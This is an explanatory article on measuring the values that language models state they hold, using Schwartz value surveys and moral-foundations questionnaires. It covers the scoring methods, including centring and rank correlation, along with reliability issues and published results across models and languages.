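# Questionnaires for measuring the values language models say they hold

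## What a value questionnaire asks, and what it means for a language model to answer

A value questionnaire is a set of short questions or statements (items) that psychologists use to work out what matters most to a person. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and read the answers as a ranking of the model's priorities. Some also compare that ranking with what a model chooses to do, as Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) did with seven models in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*.

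One item in the PVQ-RR, a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, describes a woman who thinks it is important to form her views independently. The respondent rates how much she is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the questionnaire to six models and added an instruction to answer without explaining, so each reply was just a list of numbers.

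Suppose a model returns 5 for this item, and 6 and 5 for the two other items that measure the same value, self-direction of thought. The average is 5.33. If the model's average over all 57 items is 4.40, subtracting it (a step called centring) leaves a score of 0.93. The researcher does the same for the other 18 values on the questionnaire and sorts the 19 scores from highest to lowest. The result is the *stated value ranking*, the order of importance among values that a researcher computes from a model's questionnaire answers.

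Those numbers are invented, but real ones look similar. Rozen and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, answer under 300 personal names. Self-direction of thought ranked first of the 19 values, with an average centred score of 1.93, and dominance over other people ranked last, at −2.59. When the same model answered as a series of people who each prized a particular value, self-direction of thought dropped to fourth. The two runs used the same questionnaire and differed only in one sentence of instruction.

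### What psychologists mean by a value

Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist whose theory underlies most of this work, treats a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, adds that values conflict. Pursuing personal success often gets in the way of helping others, so a person who cares about both has to give one more weight.

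An attitude is narrower than a value because it concerns a particular object, action or situation, but a single survey question can pick up both. Schwartz describes a four-item survey that sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" by asking about goals for their country. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists rose or fell substantially depending on whether inflation or unemployment was the main problem at the time. The item was measuring opinions about the economy as well as any lasting value behind them.

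A moral judgement is a verdict that an act is right or wrong. According to *Values* (2015), an overview of the psychological research, values include moral principles but also other priorities, such as how someone weighs personal achievement against the good of the group. Wanting an exciting life is a value in this sense, though few people would call it a moral position. Values also differ from personality traits. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, separates what people are like (traits) from what they find important or desirable (values), so an untidy person can still value order.

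Researchers rank values, rather than just list the ones a respondent endorses, mainly because the lists would look alike. In Steinert's example, two people can both believe in honesty while only one of them lets it decide hard cases. Schwartz makes the same point about behaviour. Going to church may serve tradition, conformity and security at the expense of pleasure and independence, so the balance among those values predicts churchgoing. The problem is worse with models, which tend to rate everything highly. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave a 40-item version of the questionnaire to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and to 47 people. The models' scores were systematically higher, but the average profiles of the two groups correlated at 0.91.

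A ranking also discards the distances between scores. In one run that Rozen and colleagues report, GPT-4 had the same centred score, 0.65, on six of the 19 values, so their order from first to sixth means almost nothing. The ranking doesn't show the size of the gap between those six and dominance, at −2.81, which is much more meaningful.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next word is and sampling one. The 5 in the example above was sampled this way, so a second request can return a 4. A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most probable next word, and at 1.0 it samples from its estimated probabilities unadjusted.

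Single answers can be noisy. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that when 50 models each received three items twice with identical prompts, the two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of the valid pairs. Averages were more consistent. For 35 items that appeared in more than one questionnaire, the models' average scores correlated at 0.915 between the two appearances. This is why researchers ask many times and average the answers, and why one screenshot of a chatbot rating its own values is weak evidence. A low temperature does not remove the noise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, set it to 0.2 and asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict which emoji went with a tweet. Over half of the queries produced inconsistent answers across five runs.

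A language model works only from the text in its context window, which in a new session includes none of its earlier answers. It therefore can't try to be consistent with them, as a person retaking a questionnaire might. Within one session it can, and researchers differ in whether they allow this. Rozen and colleagues put all 57 items into a single prompt, so the model could fit later answers to earlier ones. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), Kovač, Portelas and colleagues asked each item separately after the same short conversation, which prevents one answer from influencing the next.

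The context window can also hold instructions that come before the questions. A system prompt is a standing instruction from whoever deploys the model. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a particular person or character, such as Gandalf, one of the personas Kovač and colleagues used. Either can change the answers, so the respondent is best thought of as the model together with everything in its context window. Two papers that both report "GPT-4's values" may therefore have questioned different respondents.

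### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is. One check is to repeat the questionnaire and compare the results (test-retest reliability). Another is to see whether items meant to measure the same value vary together across respondents, which psychologists call internal consistency. They usually summarise it with Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that approaches 1 as the items vary more closely together. Low internal consistency is not always a fault. In a sample of Israeli students, Schwartz found alphas from 0.37 for tradition to 0.79 for hedonism, and attributed the low ones to short scales designed to cover different sides of a value. The power items, for instance, cover both wealth and authority.

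An instrument is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. A measure can be reliable without being valid, as the emoji task shows. Zhang and colleagues computed how often each model repeated its most frequent answer and how often that answer was correct. The repetition rate exceeded the accuracy rate by 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.39 for GPT-4o, so anyone who took repetition as a sign of accuracy would have trusted answers that were often wrong.

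Unlike an emoji task, a value questionnaire has no answer key, so evidence of its validity has to come from outside the questionnaire. Schwartz worried that people might claim values that don't guide what they do, and looked for links between their answers and their behaviour. Israeli economics students scored 3.54 on power and humanities students scored 2.66, which is the difference one would expect if the scores tracked something that also guides the choice of a degree. Evidence of this kind does not automatically apply to a new population, so researchers would need to collect it again for language models.

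### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure of agreement between rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho). For each value, take the difference d between its two ranks and square it. Add up the squares and, for n values with no ties, compute

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones come out around 0. Here is an example with five values:

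| Value | Rank on Monday | Rank on Friday | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Universalism | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Power | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. That sounds like decent agreement, though the top value has changed.

The coefficient counts every position equally, so agreement about the bottom of the list can hide disagreement at the top. If Friday's ranking had reversed the first four values and left power in last place, ρ would be 0, not −1. This matters for models because they agree so heavily about what comes last. Dominance was last or next to last in every model ranking that Rozen and colleagues tabulated, and it is last in their human data too. They found correlations above 0.8 between many model rankings and the human one, and some of that correlation comes from agreement about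 the low rank of dominance.

Psychologists measure the stability of values in two ways, and Kovač and colleagues applied both to language models. *Ipsative stability* is whether one respondent's values stay in the same order, such as whether Jack always puts tradition above benevolence. *Rank-order stability* is whether the respondents in a group stay in the same order on a given value, such as whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does. Studies of people compare answers from two points in time, while Kovač and colleagues compared answers from conversations on different topics.

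The two can come apart entirely. In this invented table, each cell gives a respondent's centred score in one conversation and then in another.

| Respondent | Benevolence | Security | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.4 | −1.7 → −1.3 |
| B | 1.2 → 1.2 | 0.3 → 0.3 | −1.5 → −1.5 |
| C | 0.9 → 1.5 | 0.4 → 0.2 | −1.3 → −1.7 |

Every respondent ranks the values in the same order in both conversations (benevolence, security, tradition), so ipsative stability is perfect. But the order of the respondents reverses on all three values. For example, A rates benevolence higher than the other respondents do in the first conversation and lower than they do in the second. A study of a single model with no personas can measure only ipsative stability, because rank-order stability needs a population, either several models or one model playing several people.

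### Three readings of the answers

Even if a model's ranking of values is the same every time, it is unclear what the ranking measures. *STONIC* (2026), a proposal for how to profile model values, points out that portrait questionnaires infer value priorities from reactions to described people rather than observing values directly. This is also true for human respondents, but there is much less agreement about what underlies a model's reactions.

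On one reading, the answers reflect a disposition. Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as a latent and stable preference structure that shows in its judgements across many contexts, and they sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models to estimate it as a distribution of answers. If they are right, repeated answers should scatter around a fixed centre, which averaging should recover. A preceding chat about chess should not change the order of the model's values. Instructions might shift the answers somewhat, but later answers should tend to drift back.

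The answers can also be read as predictions of what an AI assistant would say. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a model as something like an author who has learned to write many characters. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a product, then refines one of them, the Assistant. The 5 would be the number that this character would plausibly give. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, offer some support. They found that post-training raised the tendency to describe a warm, meaningful inner life in 62 of 67 models. They also found models that mostly denied distress when answering as themselves (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1) but endorsed it far more when simulating a human (0.47). Their items concern inner experience, so applying the result to values is an extrapolation,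 though a natural one. This reading also predicts good repeatability, since the character stays the same. Context should matter little unless it suggests that the Assistant is a different sort of character than usual.

The answers may instead belong to one of many roles, each with its own ranking of values, and there may be no further fact about which ranking is the model's own. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has noted that model personas can be unstable and raised the possibility that another character sometimes takes the Assistant's place. If the answers do belong to a role, the same prompt should call up the same role and give much the same ranking, unless it leaves the role open, in which case answers could vary widely. A change of context could reorder the values even when its topic is unrelated to them, and a persona prompt should reorder them a lot, but coherently. Rozen and colleagues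 did find coherent changes when they told models to answer as a person with a given value. Related values mostly rose with it and opposed ones fell. Without a persona, they found either almost no variation between runs or inconsistent answers about the same value, and concluded that one cannot treat models as individuals with a coherent set of priorities.

All three readings allow for a ranking that repeats well under a fixed prompt, so a high test-retest correlation does little to decide between them. Plisiecki and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between scores on the same items eight months apart, across 41 models, but someone who believed in dispositions could cite that result just as well as they do. Changing the context is more informative. Even so, the Assistant and role readings overlap, because Marks and colleagues hold that the Assistant is itself one character among many,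 though they say they are unsure how complete their account is.

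## Schwartz value surveys: from item ratings to a ranking of values

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on language models, reports that researchers who assess the models' values use Schwartz's theory more than any other, often through the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) or the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). The theory determines which items a researcher averages together and predicts which values a respondent will find hard to combine.

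### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz started from three things every society has to deal with: people's biological needs, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. In 1992 he proposed ten basic values, each with its own goal. Power, for example, is the pursuit of status and of control over people and resources. Benevolence is concern for the people one is in regular contact with. Universalism extends that concern to everyone and to nature, so a person devoted to their family can still score low on universalism.

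The ten values form a circle. In order around it, they are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (these two share a segment), benevolence, and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible because the same action can serve both. Quitting a job to travel serves self-direction and stimulation but does little for security or conformity, which are across the circle.

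In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle more finely, into 19 values. Researchers have tested the theory in more than 80 countries, according to *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*. Because the 19 values are narrower slices of the original ten, a researcher can add them back up into ten values or into four broad groups. This is the grouping that Hadar-Shoval, Elyoseph and colleagues (2024) used in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, an early study of four chatbots:

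| Group | Values, with their finer divisions in brackets | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thought, action), stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power (dominance, resources, face) | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security (personal, societal), conformity (rules, interpersonal), tradition (tradition, humility) | Openness to change |
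| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (care, dependability), universalism (tolerance, concern, nature) | Self-enhancement |

"Face" here means protecting one's public image.

People who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours on the circle highly too, a pattern psychologists have found in hundreds of samples. Rozen and colleagues found that whether a model's answers follow this pattern depends on the prompt.

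### Four questionnaires

In the SVS, respondents read the name of a value with a short explanation, such as politeness (courtesy), and rate how important it is as a guiding principle in their life. The PVQ, which Schwartz and colleagues introduced in 2001, is less direct because respondents instead rate how similar a described person is to them.

| Questionnaire | Items | What the respondent rates | Scale | Values scored |
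|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 56 or 57 | Importance of a named value as a guiding principle | −1 to 7 | 10 |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | Similarity to a described person | 1 to 6 | 10 |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | Similarity to a described person | 1 to 6 | 10 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | Similarity to a described person | 1 to 6 | 19 |

Descriptions of the SVS vary a little. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) counts spirituality as an eleventh value, and notes that 21 of the items also appear in the older Rokeach Value Survey. Researchers can also score the SVS on seven orientations that Schwartz devised for comparing societies. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) did this to check whether models had taken on the cultural personas in their prompts. Wealth and authority count towards "hierarchy", and ambition counts towards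 "mastery". Results for hierarchy and power are therefore not interchangeable, even if the model answered the same items.

Neither scale is symmetrical. On the PVQ, two of the six options express dissimilarity and four express similarity, because most people find most values at least somewhat desirable and the extra options help separate mild from strong approval. On the SVS, −1 is the only option for a value the respondent opposes.

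The portrait format makes the questions easier for people who aren't used to rating abstract nouns. The PVQ-RR suits respondents as young as 11 and those without a Western education. People also seem to answer the portrait format more consistently. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of 34 articles that used Schwartz's instruments, found the best evidence of internal consistency for the PVQ versions. These advantages are a weaker reason to prefer the PVQ for language models, which have no trouble with abstract nouns.

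The questionnaire's length matters more. The PVQ-21 has only two items for most values, so changing one answer by a point moves the value's average by half a point. On the PVQ-RR, which has three items for every value, the same change moves it by a third of a point. The main advantage of the PVQ-21 is its human data. It is part of the European Social Survey, so *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) could compare models with 50,116 respondents from the survey's eleventh wave. The survey's response options run from 1 (very much like me) to 6 (not like me at all), so researchers who don't reverse the numbers will get the ranking upside down.

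### Giving the questionnaire to a model

The standard PVQ instruction is to say how much the described person "is like you", which assumes that the respondent has values to compare with that person's. Rozen and colleagues kept that wording. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues reasoned that models have no values of their own and need a prompt to respond as if they did. The researchers therefore told each chatbot that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each statement reflected the style the creators wanted.

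A chatbot could know what its developer intended and still describe itself differently, so its answers to a prompt that appeals to its creators are best read as a report on the developer's intentions. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues ran the questionnaire ten more times with a slightly reworded prompt and found very similar answers, but they changed only the sentence structure and some words, so it is still unclear how much the appeal to the creators contributed. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* instead kept the interviewer's script, including the request to "listen to each description", although the models were reading text.

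The human PVQ has male and female versions so that respondents read about someone of their own gender. A model has no gender to match, and associations from its training text may make it respond differently to "he wants to be in charge" and "she wants to be in charge". Rozen and colleagues used the male version in half of their runs and the female version in the rest, which averages out any such difference. The sample items that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues print use "they", which avoids the choice but departs from the gendered wording.

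Most researchers then ask for only a number, as Rozen and colleagues did, and *People Are Not Just Their Countries* specified a whole number. This makes the answers easy to process automatically, but it hides how the model understood the item. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Gemini's answer that, as a large language model, its success is measured by how well it performs its functions, such as giving helpful responses. Schwartz's achievement value is about personal success by social standards. If Gemini had returned only a 5, the researcher would have added it to the achievement score without knowing that the answer was about being useful.

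The researcher also has to decide whether to send the items together, as Rozen and colleagues did, or separately. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave each chatbot the full questionnaire ten times, each time in a new browser tab. *STONIC* made a separate request for each of the 40 items on the PVQ-40. Separate requests keep the answers independent, but 20 complete runs of the PVQ-RR then take 1,140 requests instead of 20.

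Finally, some replies contain no usable rating. The model may refuse, object that as an AI it has no values, or return text that the program can't read. If the model objects but then gives a number, the researcher has to decide whether to keep the number or treat the whole reply as a refusal. *STONIC* left every reply it couldn't parse as missing. Its panel of 35 configurations included 15 base models, which have had no chat training and often don't follow formatting instructions. It reports a questionnaire ranking for 14 configurations.

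Leaving missing answers out of the average is better than replacing them with a neutral score. Suppose a model gives 1 on two of the three items for dominance and refuses the third. The average is 1.00 if the refusal is left out, but 1.83 if it is replaced with 3.5, the midpoint of the scale. The replacement makes the model appear to value dominance more because it declined to answer.

### From ratings to scores

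Written as a formula, the centred score is:

score of a value = mean of that value's items − mean of all items

Yun, Su and Wang (2026) follow the same procedure with the PVQ-RR in *AI and My Values*, a study of whether chatbots can infer a user's values. They label the second term MRAT, for mean rating.

A small example shows why researchers bother with the subtraction. Two respondents rate three values, with one item each to keep it simple:

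| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Power | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A, rating | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Respondent B, rating | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Respondent A, centred | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Respondent B, centred | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A's 4 for power and B's 4 for benevolence almost certainly don't mean that the two respondents care about those values equally. Power is A's lowest priority, while benevolence is B's highest. A just uses higher numbers, and after centring the two have the same profile.

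Centring leaves the order of either respondent's values unchanged, because it subtracts the same number from all of that respondent's averages. This also holds when scores are averaged over repeated runs, provided every run is complete. But centring makes it fair to compare respondents who use the scale differently. This matters for models because Huang and colleagues found systematically higher scores in models than in people. Without centring, one would conclude that the models care more than people do about nearly everything.

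Centring assumes that a respondent's overall level reflects a habit of using the scale, and the scores cannot confirm this. Someone who cares more about all ten values would look the same as someone who tends to give high ratings. The questionnaires have no reverse-keyed items, which might help to separate the two.

Centred scores are also relative. On the PVQ-RR, where every value has three items, the 19 scores always add up to zero, so one score can rise only if others fall. Suppose A fills in the questionnaire again and gives power a 6. The ratings are now 6, 5 and 6, the mean is 5.67, and the centred scores are +0.33, −0.67 and +0.33. Benevolence has dropped from +1 to +0.33 although A gave it the highest possible rating both times. So when a paper reports that a model puts less weight on some value than people do, the model may have rated that value low or the other values high. The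 uncentred averages would show which, and it would be useful if more papers reported them.

Refusals cause a related problem. If A had declined to rate power, the mean of the two remaining ratings would be 5.5, and benevolence and self-direction would score +0.5 and −0.5 instead of +1 and 0. Both scores would fall, though their order would stay the same. Models probably refuse some kinds of items more than others, and if they would have rated those items low, the scores for all other values fall slightly. Two models with identical priorities would then appear to differ because they refuse at different rates.

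### The first rankings of chatbots

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues tested Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023. All four are long out of date, but the study is still one of the most detailed applications of the PVQ-RR to commercial chatbots. The researchers used the default settings and averaged ten runs for each chatbot. For each value, they compared the chatbot's centred score with the median of the scores from 49 cultural groups, which included 53,472 people in total.

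All four chatbots put more weight on universalism than the median human group did, and less on achievement, power and face. Every chatbot except GPT-3.5 also put more weight on self-direction than people did. The chatbots mostly put less weight on security, though GPT-3.5 was again a partial exception. Results for benevolence and conformity were mixed, with some chatbots above the human benchmark and some below it.

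The sizes of these differences are hard to judge because Hadar-Shoval and colleagues report them as t values, which divide the gap between chatbot and benchmark by a measure of how much the chatbot's answers varied between runs. A chatbot that returns nearly the same numbers every time gets a large t value even for a small gap. A high t value therefore means that the gap is unlikely to be sampling noise, but it is little evidence that the gap is big enough to matter.

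They also concluded that the questionnaire is reliable and valid for chatbots, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.74 for tradition to 0.97 for stimulation, which would be excellent in a human sample, but they computed it from 40 questionnaires completed by four chatbots. If one chatbot rates all the stimulation items high and another rates them low, alpha will be high because the chatbots differ, even if each one's answers vary randomly around its own average.

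The correlations between values also come from only four chatbots, so they are weak evidence whether or not they match the theory. They fit the circle only in part. Conformity and hedonism correlated at −0.61, as the theory predicts for values on different sides of the circle. Self-direction and stimulation are neighbours and should have correlated positively, but they correlated at −0.47. Achievement and power, also neighbours, were close to uncorrelated at −0.07.

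As a further check, they wrote two dilemmas from mental health care, one between universalism and power and one between self-direction and tradition. The chatbots chose universalism and self-direction in all 80 answers. This agrees with the rankings, but the test was easy because the dilemmas concerned values on which the chatbots had differed most from people. Since every chatbot made the same choices, the result can't show that differences between chatbots' rankings predict differences in their choices.

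### The typical profile of an assistant model

Later work has covered many more models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews fourteen instruments for measuring models' values or cultural orientation. One comes from a 2026 study by Zhang and Han, who gave the 57-item SVS to 30 models from ten developers and required answers as bare numbers on the nine-point scale. They collected over 50,000 ratings, or roughly 29 per item for each model if spread evenly. That should be plenty to average out sampling noise, and direct ratings of named values usefully complement the work with portraits. Didenko and colleagues describe the study's design but not the order of values it found. They also report that only three of the fourteen instruments came with any reliability statistic, and Zhang and Han's did not.

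The questionnaire studies that rank values mostly agree on which come highest and lowest. *STONIC* ranks self-direction, universalism and benevolence highest and power last, in a 2026 panel of open-weight models from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Loewen-Colón, Heblich and Birkenbach (2025), in *Research: Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave the PVQ-RR to popular models including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini. They found that the models generally emphasized universalism and concern for others but differed noticeably in benevolence, self-direction and following rules. Benevolence and rule-following were also sources of disagreement in 2023, which suggests that although models value benevolence on average, a particular model may not.

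Two benchmarks that don't rely on a standard questionnaire give similar results. In *Value Portrait* (2025), which tested 44 models using responses to realistic situations, most models prioritised benevolence, security and self-direction. Value Compass, which is based on text that models generate, ranks universalism, benevolence, security and self-direction highest, achievement, conformity and tradition in the middle, and stimulation, hedonism and power lowest. So the general shape of the profile isn't just a product of the portrait format. But these patterns across many models don't show whether a single model's questionnaire ranking matches the values expressed in its own text.

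The profile is also close to the usual human one. Across cultures, people tend to put benevolence first and power last. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a comparison of the morals that people and models draw from stories, cites earlier findings that cultures differ mainly in how strongly they endorse the less popular values, such as power. The 2023 chatbots scored even lower on power than people do, and higher on universalism.

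Studies agree much less about the middle of the ranking, and some of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing comparisons between values within a model with comparisons between models and people. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* summarises the literature as showing that models lean towards universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and cites Hadar-Shoval and colleagues among the sources. Yet Hadar-Shoval and colleagues found that security was mostly lower in chatbots than in people. Both can be true. If a model's centred score for security is +0.3 and the human benchmark is +0.6, security may still be one of the model's higher values. This doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because *Value Portrait* and *STONIC* both compare values within a model, and security is in the top group only in *Value Portrait*. The choice of models and instrument probably accounts for some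 of the rest.

Part of the profile may reflect a model's default picture of people in general. Yun and colleagues had 20 people chat with an AI companion for a month, then had a model predict their PVQ-RR answers from the logs. The predictions were too high on self-direction and too low on tradition. These errors are in the same direction as the usual model profile, as one would expect if a model relies on that default when it has little information about a person. However, the sample is small, and people may not talk about tradition much with a bot.

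A few studies have looked for systematic differences between models. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek rated achievement and power lower than ChatGPT and Gemini did, and linked this to the collectivist leanings of Chinese training text. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek should have rated benevolence and universalism higher, but it did not. Because the comparison included only one Chinese model, the effect of training text is hard to separate from other differences between developers.

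Model size also seems to matter. In *Value Portrait*, larger models gave clearly different scores to different values, while smaller models in the same family gave similar scores to all of them. A small model's ranking of values therefore depends on very small differences in score.

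## Moral-foundations questionnaires

Several of Schwartz's values, such as hedonism and achievement, have little to do with right and wrong, so researchers interested only in a model's moral priorities often use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) instead. They also tend to interpret its results politically, because liberals and conservatives answer it differently.

### The theory and the dispute over its list

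According to moral foundations theory, people everywhere share a few kinds of moral intuition, and each culture builds its own morality on them. In 2004 the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed five: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority (respect for hierarchy and tradition) and purity (avoiding physical and spiritual contamination). The theory's founders call care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together.

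The founders never treated the list as final. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) replaced fairness with equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match what people contribute). Across 19 nations, people's scores on the two correlated at only 0.21 on average, and in Belgium they were essentially unrelated. Other researchers have added liberty to the list.

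Some critics would replace the MFQ's five foundations with a new set. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping Morality with a Compass*, derive seven moral domains from the different ways people cooperate. Their data supported those seven but not the MFQ's five. By contrast, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports finding the same five foundations across 30 societies, though the items were related to the foundations somewhat differently in Western and non-Western ones.

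There may also be fewer than five distinct foundations. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) describes a sample of 1,282 Norwegians in which care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and the three binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two groups were only 0.08 to 0.37. If a model's answers correlate in a similar way, the order of its loyalty, authority and purity scores matters much less than the gap between those scores and its scores for care and fairness.

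### Two questionnaires

The MFQ has 30 scored items in two parts. In the relevance part, respondents rate considerations such as "Whether or not someone was cruel" by how much they matter when deciding whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the agreement part, they rate statements such as "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each foundation has three items in each part, and its score is the average of all six. Two unscored items, one of which asks whether being good at maths is morally relevant, help catch people who aren't paying attention.

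Suppose a model gives 5 to all three relevance items for care. It gives 4 and 5 to two of the agreement items, but 1 to the third, which states that killing a human being can never be right. Its care score, the mean of the six ratings, is 4.17. The low answer may reflect a view about self-defence rather than a lack of concern for others.

The MFQ-2, which Atari and colleagues published in 2023, has 36 new statements, six for each of the six foundations. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). One equality item is "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income", and one proportionality item is "I think people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute".

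Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance format because it had lowered internal consistency and confused some researchers. In one of their early samples, Cronbach's alpha for the old questionnaire ranged from 0.64 for fairness to 0.86 for purity. In a later sample, alpha for the new one ranged from 0.78 for proportionality to 0.89 for care.

The fairness items on the MFQ are mostly about rights, justice and unfair treatment, whereas most of the equality items on the MFQ-2 are about everyone having the same money or resources. The two scores are not interchangeable, because a model could score near the top on fairness and near the bottom on equality without being inconsistent.

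### From foundation scores to a ranking

A researcher ranks the foundations by sorting their five or six average scores. This ranking covers only moral concerns, so a model that puts purity last may still rate it above pleasure or wealth. A Schwartz ranking includes all of these.

Researchers also usually leave the scores uncentred. A model can therefore score 5 on every foundation, whereas a centred Schwartz score can rise only if others fall.

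Two models can have the same ranking at very different levels. The example below uses real averages from Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, who gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages. These are the Russian results for two of them, with centred scores added:

| Foundation | GPT-3.5-Turbo | MistralNeMo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, centred | MistralNeMo, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.99 | 4.09 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
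| Proportionality | 4.77 | 3.75 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Authority | 4.49 | 3.55 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Loyalty | 4.40 | 3.32 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Purity | 3.92 | 3.15 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Equality | 3.14 | 2.63 | −1.1 | −0.8 |

The two models rank the foundations in the same order, so Spearman's ρ is 1. Yet GPT-3.5-Turbo rated purity, its fifth-ranked foundation, higher than MistralNeMo rated proportionality, its second. GPT-3.5-Turbo's raw score for purity is higher than MistralNeMo's, but its centred score is slightly lower. As with the Schwartz questionnaires, neither version of the MFQ has reverse-keyed items, and the ratings alone can't show which comparison is right.

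### What models have answered

In the best-known early study, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the 30-item MFQ to Google's PaLM and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They asked each question 50 times in separate prompts and kept the most common answer. Each prompt contained a sample item with a randomly chosen rating, so that no single example would bias the results. The relevance instruction asked how relevant a consideration is in determining right and wrong, whereas the original asks people about their own thinking. A model could therefore reasonably have answered it as a question about morality in general.

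They then compared each model with groups of liberals, moderates and conservatives by adding up the absolute differences between their scores on the five foundations. The GPT-3 version they call DaVinci2 was closest to the conservatives in a sample of anonymous internet users, at a distance of 1.23, compared with 1.48 for moderates and 4.03 for liberals. Most of the other models were also closest to a conservative group, though sometimes by a small margin. PaLM's distance was 0.90 from Korean conservatives and 0.93 from Korean moderates.

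This method makes a model that rates all the foundations alike look conservative. If liberals average 4 on care and fairness and 2 on the other three foundations, while conservatives average 3 on all five, then a model that answers 3 to every question is at distance 0 from the conservatives and 5 from the liberals, even though it has expressed no moral priorities. DaVinci2's profile was fairly flat, with fairness and care somewhat higher than the rest, so the result may reflect how weakly these models distinguished between foundations more than it reflects their politics. Oddly, a conservative persona moved DaVinci2 further from the conservative internet users.

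Aksoy's December 2024 study tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and MistralNeMo. Each model completed the MFQ-2 100 times per language in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. To prevent refusals, the prompt banned words such as "cannot" and "unfortunately". It also banned negative sentences about the subject, which may have discouraged the models from choosing "does not describe me at all".

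Care ranked first in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and language, and equality ranked last or tied for last in 26. The scores varied much more than the rankings. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 3.60 on care in Arabic and 4.99 in Russian. Aksoy concluded that the models adapt to each language rather than applying English moral norms to all of them.

The scores change with the language, but not necessarily towards the views of the people who speak it. Japanese respondents had the lowest care score (3.03) of the 19 nations Atari and colleagues surveyed. GPT-4o-mini averaged 4.95 on care in Japanese, its highest care score in any of the eight languages.

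The most recent results come from Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. In April 2026 they gave the 30-item MFQ to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, five times each in English and Chinese. The models generally scored higher on fairness and care than on loyalty, authority and purity. They differed within this pattern, with DeepSeek-V3.2 scoring relatively high on authority and purity. Scores for all three binding foundations tended to be higher in Chinese than in English, while fairness scores tended to be lower.

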